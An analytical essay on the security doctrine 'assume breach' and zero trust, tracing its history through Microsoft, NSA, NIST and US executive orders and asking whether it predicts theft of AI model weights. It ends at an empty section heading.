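# "Assume breach" in security engineering: what the doctrine assumes, and whether it predicts that AI model weights will be stolen

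## What does "assume breach" ask an engineer to do?

Engineers who follow "assume breach", a principle of computer security, design and run a system as if an attacker already had access to part of it, even if they have seen no sign of one. Microsoft, which has worked this way on its cloud services for many years, describes it as a mindset that guides its investments, design decisions and daily operations. The company treats every application, service, identity and network, including its own, as "insecure and already compromised".

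Engineers traditionally concentrated on the perimeter, the boundary between an organisation's network and the outside. Firewalls and email filters kept strangers out, and organisations largely trusted any person or machine already inside. Engineers who assume breach withdraw that trust. The best-known architecture for doing this is zero trust, in which the system trusts no user, device or network location by default and checks each request for access. Engineers still defend the perimeter, and Microsoft still counts keeping attackers out as a critical part of the work, but they also plan for attackers getting in.

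### From a phishing email to the target

In 2022 a large American operator of critical infrastructure asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal body that helps such operators defend their networks, to try to break in. CISA sent a red team, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, using the methods of real attackers. The team had three months, and its only goal was to gain access to certain "sensitive business systems" (CISA, 2023). Those systems were the target asset, the particular thing an attacker wants. In another intrusion it might be a signing key, a customer database or a file of AI model weights.

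The team began with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to open a file or give up a password. It sent tailored emails to seven employees, corresponded with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. The invitation led to a web page the team controlled. The deception worked on two of the seven, and the team gained access to a computer at each of two sites.

Each computer gave the team a foothold, an attacker's first working access inside a network. A foothold is usually worth little in itself, but these two were useful because an ordinary employee's computer could query the organisation's directory of users, machines and permissions. The directory showed that several ordinary accounts had administrative rights over one server. The team sent the holders of those accounts a second round of emails, and one of them fell for it.

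The team then began lateral movement, which means spreading from its foothold to other machines and accounts inside the network. It moved from the third employee's computer to a misconfigured server, and from there it took over the domain controller, which checks every user's identity on a Windows network. The team could then forge credentials. It reached machines at several other sites and finally took full control of all the workstations connected to the server the operator used to manage its staff's devices. Three of those workstations belonged to people who worked with the target systems.

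The team did not get into either of the two target servers that trusted staff at the operator had named. A prompt for a second proof of identity (multifactor authentication) blocked its login to one. It had worked out a route to the other that looked viable, but the three months ran out before it could try. CISA rated the organisation's defences as mature, but nobody there noticed any of this, even when the team later tried to provoke a response.

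This is a single test, and its results can be read in two ways. The intruders got in by emailing a small number of employees and then moved around almost freely, but they reached neither server. A security control protected one server, and the three-month test ended before they could reach the other. A foreign intelligence service would not face that time limit. However, the operator did nothing to improve its chances during those months because it did not know the intruders were there.

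The team's task ended at access, so it never came to exfiltration, the stage at which an intruder moves stolen data out of the victim's systems. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, describe that stage as collecting, encrypting and extracting information. Their paper, written at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, introduced the "intrusion kill chain", a division of an attack into seven stages:

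1. reconnaissance, in which the attacker picks and researches a target;
2. weaponisation, in which the attacker packs malicious code into something harmless-looking, such as a PDF;
3. delivery, by email attachment, website or USB stick;
4. exploitation, when the code runs;
5. installation of a lasting back door;
6. command and control, when the back door opens a channel to the attacker outside;
7. actions on objectives, when the intruder finally goes after what they came for.

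Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this list that attackers "have no inherent advantage over defenders", because an intruder has to get through every stage and a defender can end the attempt by stopping any one of them. They also criticised security teams that wait until after the compromise to respond, and urged them to detect attacks earlier in the chain. That advice is in slight tension with "assume breach", though the two are compatible. Six of the seven stages cover getting in and setting up, and the last includes all of the intruder's movement from foothold to target asset.

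MITRE, a non-profit, describes that last stretch in more detail in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. The current version sorts attackers' goals into 15 groups. Ten of them come between "initial access" and "exfiltration" in MITRE's order, including stealing passwords, mapping the network, moving through it and collecting data. An intruder need not pursue all ten, but each one they do pursue gives defenders another activity to block or notice.

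*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014), a Microsoft white paper on stolen logins, describes the attacker's view of a network as a graph of computers and accounts, with a link wherever control of one gives access to another. Unlike a chain, a graph can have several paths to the same target. Each password the intruder steals adds links, and the intruder repeats the process until some path reaches the target. If a laptop leads to the target through a file server and also through a helpdesk account, closing the first route defeats one attempt but leaves the second route open. To keep the intruder from the target for good, the defender must cut every path or notice the search in time.

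### Planning for the intruder as well as the wall

If the operator had spent its whole budget on the perimeter, nothing it bought would have limited the intruders once two employees opened the wrong file. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US standards agency's reference document on the subject, that once attackers are past the perimeter, "further lateral movement is unhindered". That is a little too strong, since few networks are completely open inside. The operator in CISA's test had divided its network both logically and geographically, but the red team crossed those divisions anyway. Internal divisions help only if somebody has considered how an intruder with a stolen account would get around them.

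Jungles and colleagues explain that a strong perimeter does not stop an attacker who has taken over a legitimate employee's account, or an employee with bad intentions. Inside the perimeter, organisations often use the same long-lived administrative passwords for everything from a print server to the domain controller, so one stolen password can give access to many systems. They also criticise planners, who tend to stop their analysis and declare "game over" when the attacker gains administrative access, even though the organisation still has to do business and still has things to lose.

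NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) follows the same attack through a traditional network and a zero-trust one. An attacker takes over an employee's device over the internet. In the traditional network, the attacker uses the employee's login, maps the network, gains higher privileges and reaches vast stores of data. In the zero-trust network, the attacker can still pass as both the employee and the device, but reaches only what policy allows that employee on that device, while monitoring looks for odd behaviour. NSA grants that "a level of compromise occurs" even then. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from an agency that recommends zero trust, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't measure how well the approach works. It also assumes a mature installation. NSA warns that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always acting as if a breach were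 under way, and that much or all of the benefit is lost if they let up.

An engineer who plans for an intruder has to answer questions that a perimeter-only design leaves open. These are close to the questions that, according to Jungles and colleagues, attackers ask once they have a foothold: which assets do we want, who has access to them, and where can we steal those people's credentials?

- What would an attacker want here, and where is it? In NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) the advice is to work "from the inside out": protect the critical data and services first, and then every path that leads to them.
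- What can this account, or this computer, reach? The operator's device-management server could reach every workstation connected to it, and so could anyone who controlled the server. Microsoft now tells its customers to minimise the "blast radius", meaning the damage that one compromised part can do to the rest.
- Who would notice? At the operator, nobody did. Microsoft puts the question to itself by having a full-time red team attack its live systems without telling the engineers who run them. The defenders, its "blue team", have to treat each attack as real.
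- How does someone revoke the intruder's access, and how would they know it had worked? Changing a stolen password may achieve little, because the intruder may have left other software behind and can use it to steal the new one.
- How much data could leave, and by what route, before anyone stopped it?

The controls that answer these questions make up most of the practical side of the doctrine. They aim at containment, which means limiting what an intruder can reach and how long they stay. Jungles and colleagues want attitudes to shift in the same direction, "from prevention alone to containment after breach". They expect modest results from protective measures, which make it harder for a determined attacker to stay hidden and, with enough obstacles, may cause the attacker to trip an alarm.

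### Three things the phrase can mean

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, points out that a thief avoids the cost of training and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Published estimates put the training cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A state that stole the weights would also gain a capability that a rival may have meant to keep from it.

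Weights are also an unusually clear target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the research ideas behind a model, which are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, so it makes sense to ask whether an attacker will get this one asset.

People use "assume breach" in more than one sense, so it can seem to answer whether AI model weights will be stolen. As an instruction to designers, it means something like "build the servers that hold the weights as if an attacker already controlled a researcher's laptop." NSA's 2026 wording is also an instruction, telling organisations to operate and defend their resources on the assumption that an adversary is already present. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it should be judged by whether following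 it makes systems safer and what trade-offs that involves.

As a claim about entry, "assume breach" is a prediction that an attacker will sooner or later control, for example, a researcher's laptop. The doctrine's advocates often say this outright. Microsoft describes major security events "not as a matter of if, but when", Jungles and colleagues write that intrusions "will inevitably occur", and NSA wrote in 2021 that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". For a large organisation over several years, this seems hard to dispute. CISA's team approached only seven employees to get its first two footholds, and a company with thousands of employees gives an attacker thousands of people to try.

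The claim about the asset, that "sooner or later an attacker will have the weights," goes further. Neither Microsoft nor NSA makes a claim like this when defining the principle. Jungles and colleagues come closest when they allow that even a very restricted environment may have a weak link that a determined adversary could exploit, but they then recommend several layers of obstacles between that weak link and the attacker's goal.

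Part of the confusion comes from the word "breach", which in the news means a loss of data but in "assume breach" means that somebody has got in. Rose and colleagues use both senses within a few lines, writing that zero-trust models assume an attacker is present and that zero-trust architecture is meant to prevent data breaches. The architecture could not prevent data breaches if an attacker's presence already meant that the data was lost.

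Someone might still try to derive a forecast about weights from the doctrine in two ways. The first starts from the instruction and argues that serious engineers would hardly go to this trouble unless they expected to lose what they were guarding. The second starts from the claim about entry and argues that if somebody will certainly get in, a patient intruder will eventually find a path to the asset. It remains to be tested whether either argument holds for weights in particular. CISA's exercise lends the argument from entry some support, since the intruders might have succeeded with a few more weeks. But it also shows that an intruder who gets in can still be stopped, because a login prompt at one of the two servers blocked them even though they had a foothold, forged credentials and a workstation next door.

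## Where did the doctrine come from?

Security engineers were arguing against relying on the perimeter several years before Microsoft named a strategy "assume breach". Some thought that ordinary business would make the perimeter useless, while others thought that intruders would keep getting through it no matter how much an organisation spent to keep them out.

### The Jericho Forum and Richard Bejtlich

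The Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, formed around 2003 and spent a decade campaigning against what it called hard-perimeter security. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) reports that firewalls at the time were difficult to maintain because they had to handle more traffic of more kinds, and that the inside of the network was also vulnerable. The Forum's main argument was that companies wanted to exchange data with one another and let staff work while travelling, according to *The engineer of change*, an iTnews article from when the group published its "commandments". Nick Bleech, who also ran information security at Rolls-Royce, wrote this short list of design principles.

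The Jericho Forum (2007) wrote in a later version of the list that de-perimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable", and that it would happen within the reader's "corporate lifetime". This is a firm prediction, but only about the loss of the perimeter. A company whose suppliers log in to its systems and whose staff work from hotels has lost most of its perimeter even if no one ever breaks in. Alongside the prediction, the Forum tells readers to match the level of protection to the asset at risk and to use devices that can keep themselves secure.

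In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on the blog of the Open Group, an industry standards body, that the Forum's work was done. They called de-perimeterisation an established "fact" and pointed to cloud computing and to employees bringing their own devices to work. They were hardly neutral, but few people would dispute the point now. Even if the Forum was right, it does not follow that any particular file has been stolen.

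Richard Bejtlich specialised in network security monitoring, which means watching a network's traffic for signs of an intruder. In *The Tao of Network Security Monitoring* (2004), he offered to prepare readers for the intrusions their organisation "will suffer", and asked them to notice the word "will". He summed up his attitude as "prevention eventually fails".

He gives his reasons in the rest of that passage, which he reprinted in a 2011 post on his TaoSecurity blog, *Tao of Network Security Monitoring, Kindle Edition*. There are thousands of attackers for every defender, and they search millions of potential targets for flawed software and misconfigured applications. A defender can stop some of them but "can't prevail forever". The argument relies on repetition, because a thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, will more likely than not produce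 at least one success.

The argument strongly supports the claim about entry. It does not directly support the claim about the asset, because most of the thousands of attackers are looking for any network that will let them in, and only a few want one particular file. Bejtlich does expect some theft, but he promises that good monitoring will reduce the losses because the intruder "will spend less time stealing your secrets". He also compares a defender who believes only in prevention to a driver who thinks they will never have an accident. He recommends both careful driving and insurance, which prepares the driver for a collision without assuming that every collision will be fatal.

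Bejtlich says that he coined "prevention eventually fails" in the 2004 book, and in 2011 he thought the idea was "finally gaining ground". By then zero trust also had its name. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised it in a 2010 paper arguing that companies should stop trusting traffic merely because it came from inside their own network. Google arrived at a similar design after intruders broke into its corporate network in 2009. Its BeyondCorp programme stopped granting access because an employee was on the office network, and checked the person and the device instead. Both approaches concern what counts as evidence when someone asks for access, so an engineer could adopt either one without any view on how often intruders succeed.

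### The NSA in December 2010

In mid-December 2010, Debora Plunkett, who headed the part of the NSA responsible for protecting national security information, told a cyber security forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Fox News reported the remark, which is one of the clearest early statements of the doctrine by a government official.

Plunkett's sentence is an instruction to assume that adversaries will get in, so taken alone it commits her to nothing about how often they do. But she also predicted that the most sophisticated adversaries "are going to go unnoticed on our networks", so she expected undetected intruders even on the networks that the NSA guarded. She advised assuming that every component of a system was unsafe and adjusting accordingly. Fox News also reported that the agency thought of its task as keeping systems available and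 assuring their integrity, rather than as "security". A defender can pursue both aims with an intruder present. Neither aim is confidentiality, which is what the owner of a stolen file loses, though a reporter's one-sentence summary is weak evidence of the agency's views.

Another speaker at the forum went much further. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA and former director of national intelligence, then ran the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. He said a third-party inspection of major computer systems had found that every system of consequence contained an adversary able to "bleed all the information at will". That comes very close to the claim about the asset, and it covers every important system. In the report McConnell names neither the inspectors nor the systems, and his firm stood to gain from official alarm. He was also describing what intruders could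 take, which may be more than they took.

Plunkett spoke while WikiLeaks was publishing 250,000 American diplomatic cables. *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* (Rash, 2010) applied her remark to that case, although Plunkett had declined to discuss it. Chelsea Manning, the army private whom officials suspected of the leak, had authorised access to the network. Rash writes that anyone with the right clearance could read everything on it, including messages about Russia that were of no use to a soldier at a forward base in Iraq. Rash thought monitoring would probably have missed the copying because an authorised user was doing it, but that a supervisor who asked about the CD in a secure computer could have stopped it.

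Rash concluded that anyone who assumes a breach has to design the system so that someone who gets into the network reaches only "one set of limited data". He therefore starts from the same assumption as Plunkett but arrives at nearly the opposite of McConnell's picture.

### Microsoft moves from "prevent breach" to "assume breach"

Microsoft dates its Assume Breach strategy to 2009 in a post that John Walton, one of its security managers, wrote some time after 2016 to introduce a new team. Walton writes that Microsoft's red and blue teams had historically carried out the strategy. Because the post is retrospective, it is reasonable evidence of when the work began but weaker evidence of what the people involved meant by the phrase at the time.

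Walton explained the reasoning in a talk at a security conference in Sydney, when he was principal security manager for Office 365. He said that his group had been spending most of its money on preventing breaches and that he came to see he also had to think about responding to them. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reports him saying that "breaches are going to be a part of life" for his business and for others. He also said "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it". Microsoft continued to defend its perimeter, so this can't be literally true. He seems to have been describing the purpose of the exercises, which was to slow attackers down and speed up the response.

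The group began with tabletop exercises, in which staff from across the business talked through an imagined attack. It then had a red team attack the real infrastructure. The red team looks for a way in, plants back doors, gathers as many passwords as it can and moves through the organisation towards what Walton called "the secrets". It also takes out Microsoft's internal data and fake data, but not customers' data. If the blue team doesn't catch it within a set time, the red team deliberately trips an alarm so that the defenders still get practice.

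Walton described several measurements:

- "mean time to pwnage", from hacker slang for taking control: the average time the red team needs to do so;
- the time the blue team takes to detect the intrusion and to contain it;
- the time to recover, which should be hours or at most days. A team that measures it in months or years has, in Walton's words, "failed";
- the gap between what the red team lists as its attacks and what the blue team lists as its findings. Closing that gap is Walton's first priority after each exercise.

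The speed of recovery matters because attackers notice when defenders start to respond. They may then leave and come back later, or place back doors everywhere to keep their access.

Walton's group measured the average time its red team needed to take control, which makes sense only if the red team usually does take control. Walton also said that his red team could put its results in business terms by telling management that it now had all the customers' data. Both suggest that practitioners of the doctrine inside Microsoft expected skilled attackers to reach valuable things fairly often. This is some support for the claim about the asset, perhaps the best in the doctrine's early history. However, the published account gives no figures, and the exercises were not designed to estimate how often a real attacker would reach a particular target. They were meant to expose weaknesses that the company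 would then fix, so a red team success in one exercise should have made the same success harder in the next.

### What the July 2014 paper predicts

The 2014 white paper by Jungles, Simos and colleagues is Microsoft's most detailed early text on assuming breach. It covers credential theft, in which an attacker captures logins from one computer and uses them to get into others. Microsoft's download page, *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft, Version 1 and 2* (2014), dates the paper to 7 July 2014. According to the page, organisations should plan as though a breach "has already occurred", because Microsoft wanted to show them that they needed stronger defences.

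Matt Thomlinson, a Microsoft vice president, described the paper in his launch post as an approach that "assumes a breach will occur" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Issues New Advice on Defending Against Pass-the-Hash Attacks*). The paper's introduction asks organisations to assume that the perimeter "can be breached". Within a single launch, then, Microsoft described a breach as something that has already happened, will happen, or can happen. These are three different forecasts, but they are nearly interchangeable as premises for planning, because an engineer would do the same work under any of them.

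The paper does contain forecasts as well, mixed in with the instructions.

| Wording in Jungles and colleagues | What it does | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions "will inevitably occur" | Predicts | An attacker getting into an organisation |
| The focus shifts "from 'if' to 'when'" | Predicts, to justify a change of attitude | An attacker getting inside the network |
| Organisations "need to assume this perimeter can be breached" | Instructs | Protecting key assets from insiders as well as outsiders |
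| Computers "may be compromised at any given time" | States a possibility | Any one machine, whether or not it faces the internet |
| Organisations should "assume breach" and consider an "undetected compromise" | Instructs, and gives a possibility as the reason | Attackers who may already hold the highest administrative logins |
| Attackers "may still be able to capture credentials" | States a possibility | Theft of logins after entry, even with the recommended defences in place |
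| Containment "may be possible only if" there are several layers of obstacles | States a condition | Whether an intruder achieves their goal |

The paper firmly predicts only that attackers will get in. Its line about "if" and "when" follows a slogan, taken from the *New York Times*, that every company has been hacked whether or not it knows. That line goes only as far as the attacker who "gets inside an organization's network". The paper is less certain about what happens next. Attackers may capture logins, they may already control the administrators' accounts, and defenders may be able to contain them if the obstacles are deep enough. The conclusion, as SecurityWeek quotes it, does say that determined adversaries "will" adapt to an organisation's defences and "seek out new ways" around them, but this predicts only that they will keep trying.

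In a diagram of a typical attack, Jungles and colleagues say that an attacker who has compromised the domain controllers has "complete control over an entire organization", with all its intellectual property and personal information "in jeopardy". This does connect an intrusion to every asset, but only if the attacker first gets control of the domain controllers, and it describes the assets as at risk rather than lost. CISA's red team also controlled a domain controller, but a multifactor prompt kept it out of one target server. "Complete control" is therefore an overstatement for any asset protected by a check that the domain controller does not govern.

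The paper's refusal to treat administrative access as "game over" is harder to assess. Jungles and colleagues want organisations to plan their recovery instead, and their section on the subject shows how much work that involves:

- Restoring from a recent backup is often ineffective, because defenders rarely detect this kind of attack immediately, and by then the intruder may be in the backup as well.
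- A "tactical" recovery is a short operation to throw out a known intruder. The defenders have to plan it in secret, since intruders frequently read the organisation's email, and it comes with no guarantee.
- A "strategic" recovery can take months to plan and carry out, and may mean moving the organisation's important systems into a newly built environment.

All of this restores the organisation's control over its own accounts and machines, but it cannot bring back a file that an intruder has already copied. The objection to "game over" seems right for a company that needs its email and payroll working next week, but for the owner of a single secret it is right only until an intruder copies that secret. The paper is about regaining control of a network, so it does not discuss this difference or single out assets whose whole value an intruder could take in one copy.

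Jungles and colleagues explain containment by comparing a network to a large ship, which builders divide into compartments so that one leak doesn't sink it. Likewise, compromising one asset or several should not give an attacker all of them. They also call for an architecture that prevents initial compromises, so containment does not replace prevention.

The comparison helps separate the two claims. A shipbuilder expects a hole somewhere but has no particular reason to expect it in the compartment with the most valuable cargo. However, the comparison understates the danger to a defender, because an intruder who wants one asset, unlike a rock, will go from compartment to compartment looking for it. The safety of that asset therefore depends on how well the inner walls hold against someone trying to get through them.

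### Red, blue and green teams

Four months later, on 11 November 2014, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on how the company simulated breaches of its cloud services. It said that the practices had been in place "for many years", which fits the 2009 date, but that most customers were unaware of them. The announcement says the exercises let the company "accurately measure readiness and impacts of real-world attacks", but it gives no results. Walton's talk has more detail on what the teams timed.

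In these exercises, the blue team is continuously on call, and Microsoft says that full disclosure follows every red-team breach. Because paying people to exploit its own systems is a risk, Walton said, Microsoft checks red-team members' backgrounds and records everything they do.

Microsoft introduced the update to its red-teaming paper in milder terms than it had used in July 2014. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, starts from "the possibility" that readers' systems are at risk of a breach they don't know about, and writes of assuming that a breach "may have already taken place". He suggests that readers reconsider how much they spend on detecting and responding to breaches of their high-value assets compared with preventing attacks. *Lessons Learned*, another post on Microsoft's Azure security blog, argues from possibility to assumption, saying that breaches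 are "possible" and "therefore we need to assume" that one is "extant or imminent". The aim is to contain it "before the attacker can do damage or steal data".

That sentence from *Lessons Learned* is probably the best short statement of what Microsoft meant. The assumption requires only that a breach is possible. It also applies before the data has been stolen, while defenders can still prevent the theft. The second half of the sentence would make no sense if "assume breach" meant "assume that the data is gone."

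Walton himself kept the stronger language, writing in a later post that breaches "can and will occur". The post introduced the Green Team, which Microsoft set up in 2016 to fix the kinds of weakness that its red and blue teams kept finding. His example is passwords that developers write into source code, which red teams and real attackers search for and use to get into other systems. The Green Team helped develop tools to find and remove these passwords, and also looked for a design that would make it easier for developers to store passwords securely.

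The team found that the secure alternative, a central store called Azure Key Vault, was awkward to use. A developer had to register an application, create a credential for it and write extra code before the program could fetch anything. The Green Team helped build a software library that automatically uses the developer's identity while they write the program, then switches to an identity managed by Microsoft's cloud once the program runs there. According to Walton, developers downloaded it more than a million times in a year, which shows that it was popular but not necessarily that fewer passwords leaked.

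The Green Team's work removes some of the ways an intruder could get in and some of the links they could follow from a foothold to a target. Microsoft later combined the three functions in one group, which Microsoft's *MORSE security team takes proactive approach to finding bugs* describes as working continuously to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. Seven years after the strategy began, by Microsoft's dating, the company had added a permanent team whose job was to make breaches less likely. The people who ran "assume breach" evidently did not think the outcome of an attack was settled, even while Walton kept saying that breaches would occur.

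## What do government zero-trust documents say about breaches?

In 2010 Debora Plunkett advised building systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in, and about ten years later that advice became federal policy. An executive order that President Biden signed in May 2021 defines zero trust as a model that "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred". This is one of the official statements of the doctrine most easily read as a forecast. Agencies that wrote about zero trust before and after the order mostly used weaker wording.

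### From a guideline to an executive order

In the zero-trust guideline that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2020, Rose and colleagues write that zero-trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment". They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about access "in the face of a network viewed as compromised", and they write that machines should "always act as if an attacker is present". All three phrases describe how designers should regard the network, and none is an estimate of how likely a breach is.

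NSA used stronger language in a February 2021 advisory, where the sentence about an inevitable breach first appears. The advisory also calls zero trust an "assumed breach" model. It tells administrators in one place to assume that an adversary is already inside, and in another to assume that all devices and infrastructure "may be compromised". Within seven pages, it describes a breach as inevitable, likely and possible. Microsoft mixed its forecasts in much the same way in 2014, and in both cases the recommended work is the same whichever forecast the reader believes.

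Executive Order 14028, printed in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), evidently based its definition of zero trust on NSA's text. Much of the wording is identical, and the last sentence stops in the middle of a word, at "the combination of sever", where NSA had written "the combination of several contextual factors". Just before the sentence about inevitability, the order also says that if an attacker takes over a device, zero trust "can ensure that the damage is contained", a claim missing from NSA's summary.

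The order defines zero trust near the end, in a list of terms, and sets out its requirements in other sections. Agency heads had 60 days to write a plan for moving to zero trust, and agencies had 180 days to adopt multifactor authentication and encryption as far as federal records laws allowed. Civilian agencies also had 90 days to work out which of their unclassified data was most sensitive and under the greatest threat, and how best to store it.

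In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, turned the order into detailed requirements. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) gave civilian agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet them. Its wording is milder than the order's. A key principle is "assuming that any component can be compromised, including monitoring tools". OMB applies this principle to how far agencies should decrypt and inspect their own traffic. A device that can read everything on the network is a valuable target for an intruder, so OMB tells agencies to give such devices as little power as they can.

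The Defense Department's Zero Trust Reference Architecture, in a passage that OMB quotes, states that "no actor, system, network, or service" is trusted, whether inside or outside the perimeter. The passage doesn't mention breaches. The department's October 2022 strategy has four goals, which NSA lists as cultural adoption, secured and defended information systems, technology acceleration and zero-trust "enablement". None of these goals is a statement about what attackers will achieve.

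Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also starts from the network. In its zero-trust design principles, it advises organisations to treat every network, including their own, as hostile and to check each request for access.

In January 2026, NSA published guidelines for carrying out the Defense Department's programme. They define "assume breach" almost exactly as the agency did in 2021, but omit the word "inevitable". They also credit the principle to NIST, although none of the seven tenets in NIST's guideline has that name.

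| Document | Short wording | What the reader should assume | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guideline, August 2020 (Rose and colleagues) | "an attacker is present in the environment" | An intruder is inside, and the organisation's own network is no safer than anyone else's | Give no one access because of where they connect from; check each request and grant the minimum |
| NSA, February 2021 | "inevitable or has likely already occurred" | A breach is certain or probable, and an adversary is already present | Deny by default, log and monitor everything, prepare to assess damage and recover |
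| Executive Order 14028, May 2021 | The same words as NSA | The same | Limit access to what each user needs, look for odd activity, contain the damage |
| OMB memorandum M-22-09, January 2022 | "any component can be compromised" | An intruder could control any part, including the security tools | Isolate systems from one another, encrypt internal traffic, use logins that resist phishing |
| Defense Department's Reference Architecture, quoted by OMB | "no actor, system, network, or service" is trusted | Nobody has earned trust in advance | Verify each user, device, application and transaction continually |
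| British NCSC design principles | Trust no network, including your own | The network is hostile | Authenticate and authorise every request |
| NSA, January 2026 | "an adversary already has presence" | An intruder is inside | Plan to deny by default; log, inspect and monitor continuously |

### What "assumes" governs

In the order's sentence about an inevitable breach, the subject of the verb "assumes" is the zero-trust model, and the rest of the sentence draws a consequence for design, which is that the model always keeps access to the minimum. The assumption is a premise that designers adopt in order to limit access. Quoting the order as stating that "a breach is inevitable" leaves out "assumes" and turns the premise into an assertion. Because the sentence is part of a definition of zero trust, an agency that went ten years without an intruder would not have shown it to be wrong.

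Elsewhere, these documents use "assume" in ways that nobody could take for a forecast. Rose and colleagues write that the devices of people working remotely should assume that "all traffic is being monitored and potentially modified". Somebody may well be listening on some hotel networks, but Rose and colleagues can't have thought this was true of all of them. They want the laptop to encrypt its traffic everywhere because it cannot distinguish a safe network from a dangerous one. NSA writes that a login and a device are "assumed to be malicious until proven otherwise", which places the burden of proof on showing that they are safe.

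OMB similarly tells agencies to treat every application as reachable from the internet. It knew that many were not, since it separately ordered each agency to pick at least one internal system and make it reachable from the internet within a year.

However, the NSA seems to have believed that intruders often get in and to have chosen its premise to match. Its definition includes the word "likely," which people use for estimates and which a premise doesn't need. Rose and colleagues, for example, wrote only that an attacker is present. The NSA's definition also opens with an "acknowledgement" that threats exist inside the network as well as outside, and people acknowledge only what they take to be true.

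The order's assumption is about "a breach" somewhere in an organisation that may have thousands of machines. The order does not define the word, but the measures it sets out in response are limiting access and watching for suspicious activity, which help only while there is still something left to protect. "Breach" must therefore mean entry here, as it does in Microsoft's usage.

### The evidence for entry

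Several of these texts do predict that attackers will get in, or come close to it. The evidence they offer is thin.

Rose and colleagues state that experience has shown perimeter security to be insufficient, but they cite no incident or count. They argue mostly from changes in how people work, such as remote staff, personal devices and cloud services, and the Jericho Forum had argued from much the same changes. They also say that unauthorised lateral movement has been "one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies". This is indirect evidence of breaches, since agencies could hardly have had this problem without intruders or untrustworthy insiders.

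NSA makes the strongest claim in its own voice, that attackers from criminals to states have shown they can get through perimeter defences "with regularity". NSA is better placed than almost anyone to know. It refers to several recent, highly publicised breaches but names none of them and gives no rate, so a reader can't tell how many of the intruders got any further than the first machine.

OMB's best reason to expect that attackers will get into some accounts is that many forms of multifactor authentication fail against a good phishing site. The site can persuade an employee to type in a one-time code or approve a prompt, and attackers can fully automate this and run it cheaply at scale. CISA's red team did something similar with its invitations to an online meeting. OMB also notes that some login methods resist this attack, including the smart cards that agencies already issue, and it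 requires agency staff to use such methods, which makes this common kind of entry harder.

The executive orders mostly assert the threat without giving evidence for it. Executive Order 14028 opens by saying that the United States faces "persistent and increasingly sophisticated malicious cyber campaigns", and later orders name China as the most active and persistent threat to American networks.

The documents give no numbers to support the claim that intruders will get in, though it is easy to believe of a large federal agency. The claim's scope matters more, because the documents are about ordinary office networks, with email, laptops, contractors and visitors. NSA notes that its 2026 guidelines are most applicable to an organisation's general computing, and leaves weapons and industrial systems for possible later editions. A prediction that somebody will get into a department's email does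 not automatically extend to all its isolated systems. An intruder would have to make a second entry to reach one of those, and the documents give no figures for how likely that is.

### What the June 2025 order changed

On 16 January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) in the Federal Register, which built explicitly on his order of 2021. On 6 June President Trump amended it with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The changes included these:

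- Trump removed the passage that presented the January order as building on the 2021 one.
- He struck a scheme under which companies selling software to the government would have sent CISA machine-readable statements, with supporting evidence, that they develop software securely.
- He struck an instruction to civilian agencies to start using commercial logins that resist phishing, at least in pilot projects.
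- He kept an instruction that gave OMB three years to issue guidance to "adapt modern practices and architectures" across federal systems, but he removed the list of what the guidance had to contain. Migration to zero trust was on that list.

The June order does not use the words "zero trust", though OMB's guidance could still cover it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), interprets the order as an attempt to make responsibility for cybersecurity less concentrated in the federal government by passing some of it to industry and removing some altogether.

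Trump's order left the text of Executive Order 14028 of 2021 unchanged, including its definition of zero trust and the sentence about an inevitable breach. It amends only the January order and an older one on sanctions against foreign hackers. It also does not mention OMB's memorandum, whose deadline passed in September 2024. In January 2026, NSA still described Executive Order 14028 as requiring agencies to adopt zero trust.

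NSA calls its guidelines neither prescriptive nor mandatory. They arrange 91 of the 152 activities in the Defense Department's strategy into three phases, and an organisation that completes all three reaches what the department calls the target level. NSA may write guidelines for the remaining 61. NIST's guideline was never binding in itself, but it is still the one the other American documents cite. NIST has supplemented it with a practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, by Borchert, Howell and colleagues.

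The June order's policy section repeats the January order's ranking of China almost word for word, and nothing else in the order changes the official view of attackers. The order reduces federal duties, which may make intrusions somewhat easier, but it gives outsiders no new evidence about how often intruders succeed.

### What happens to the data

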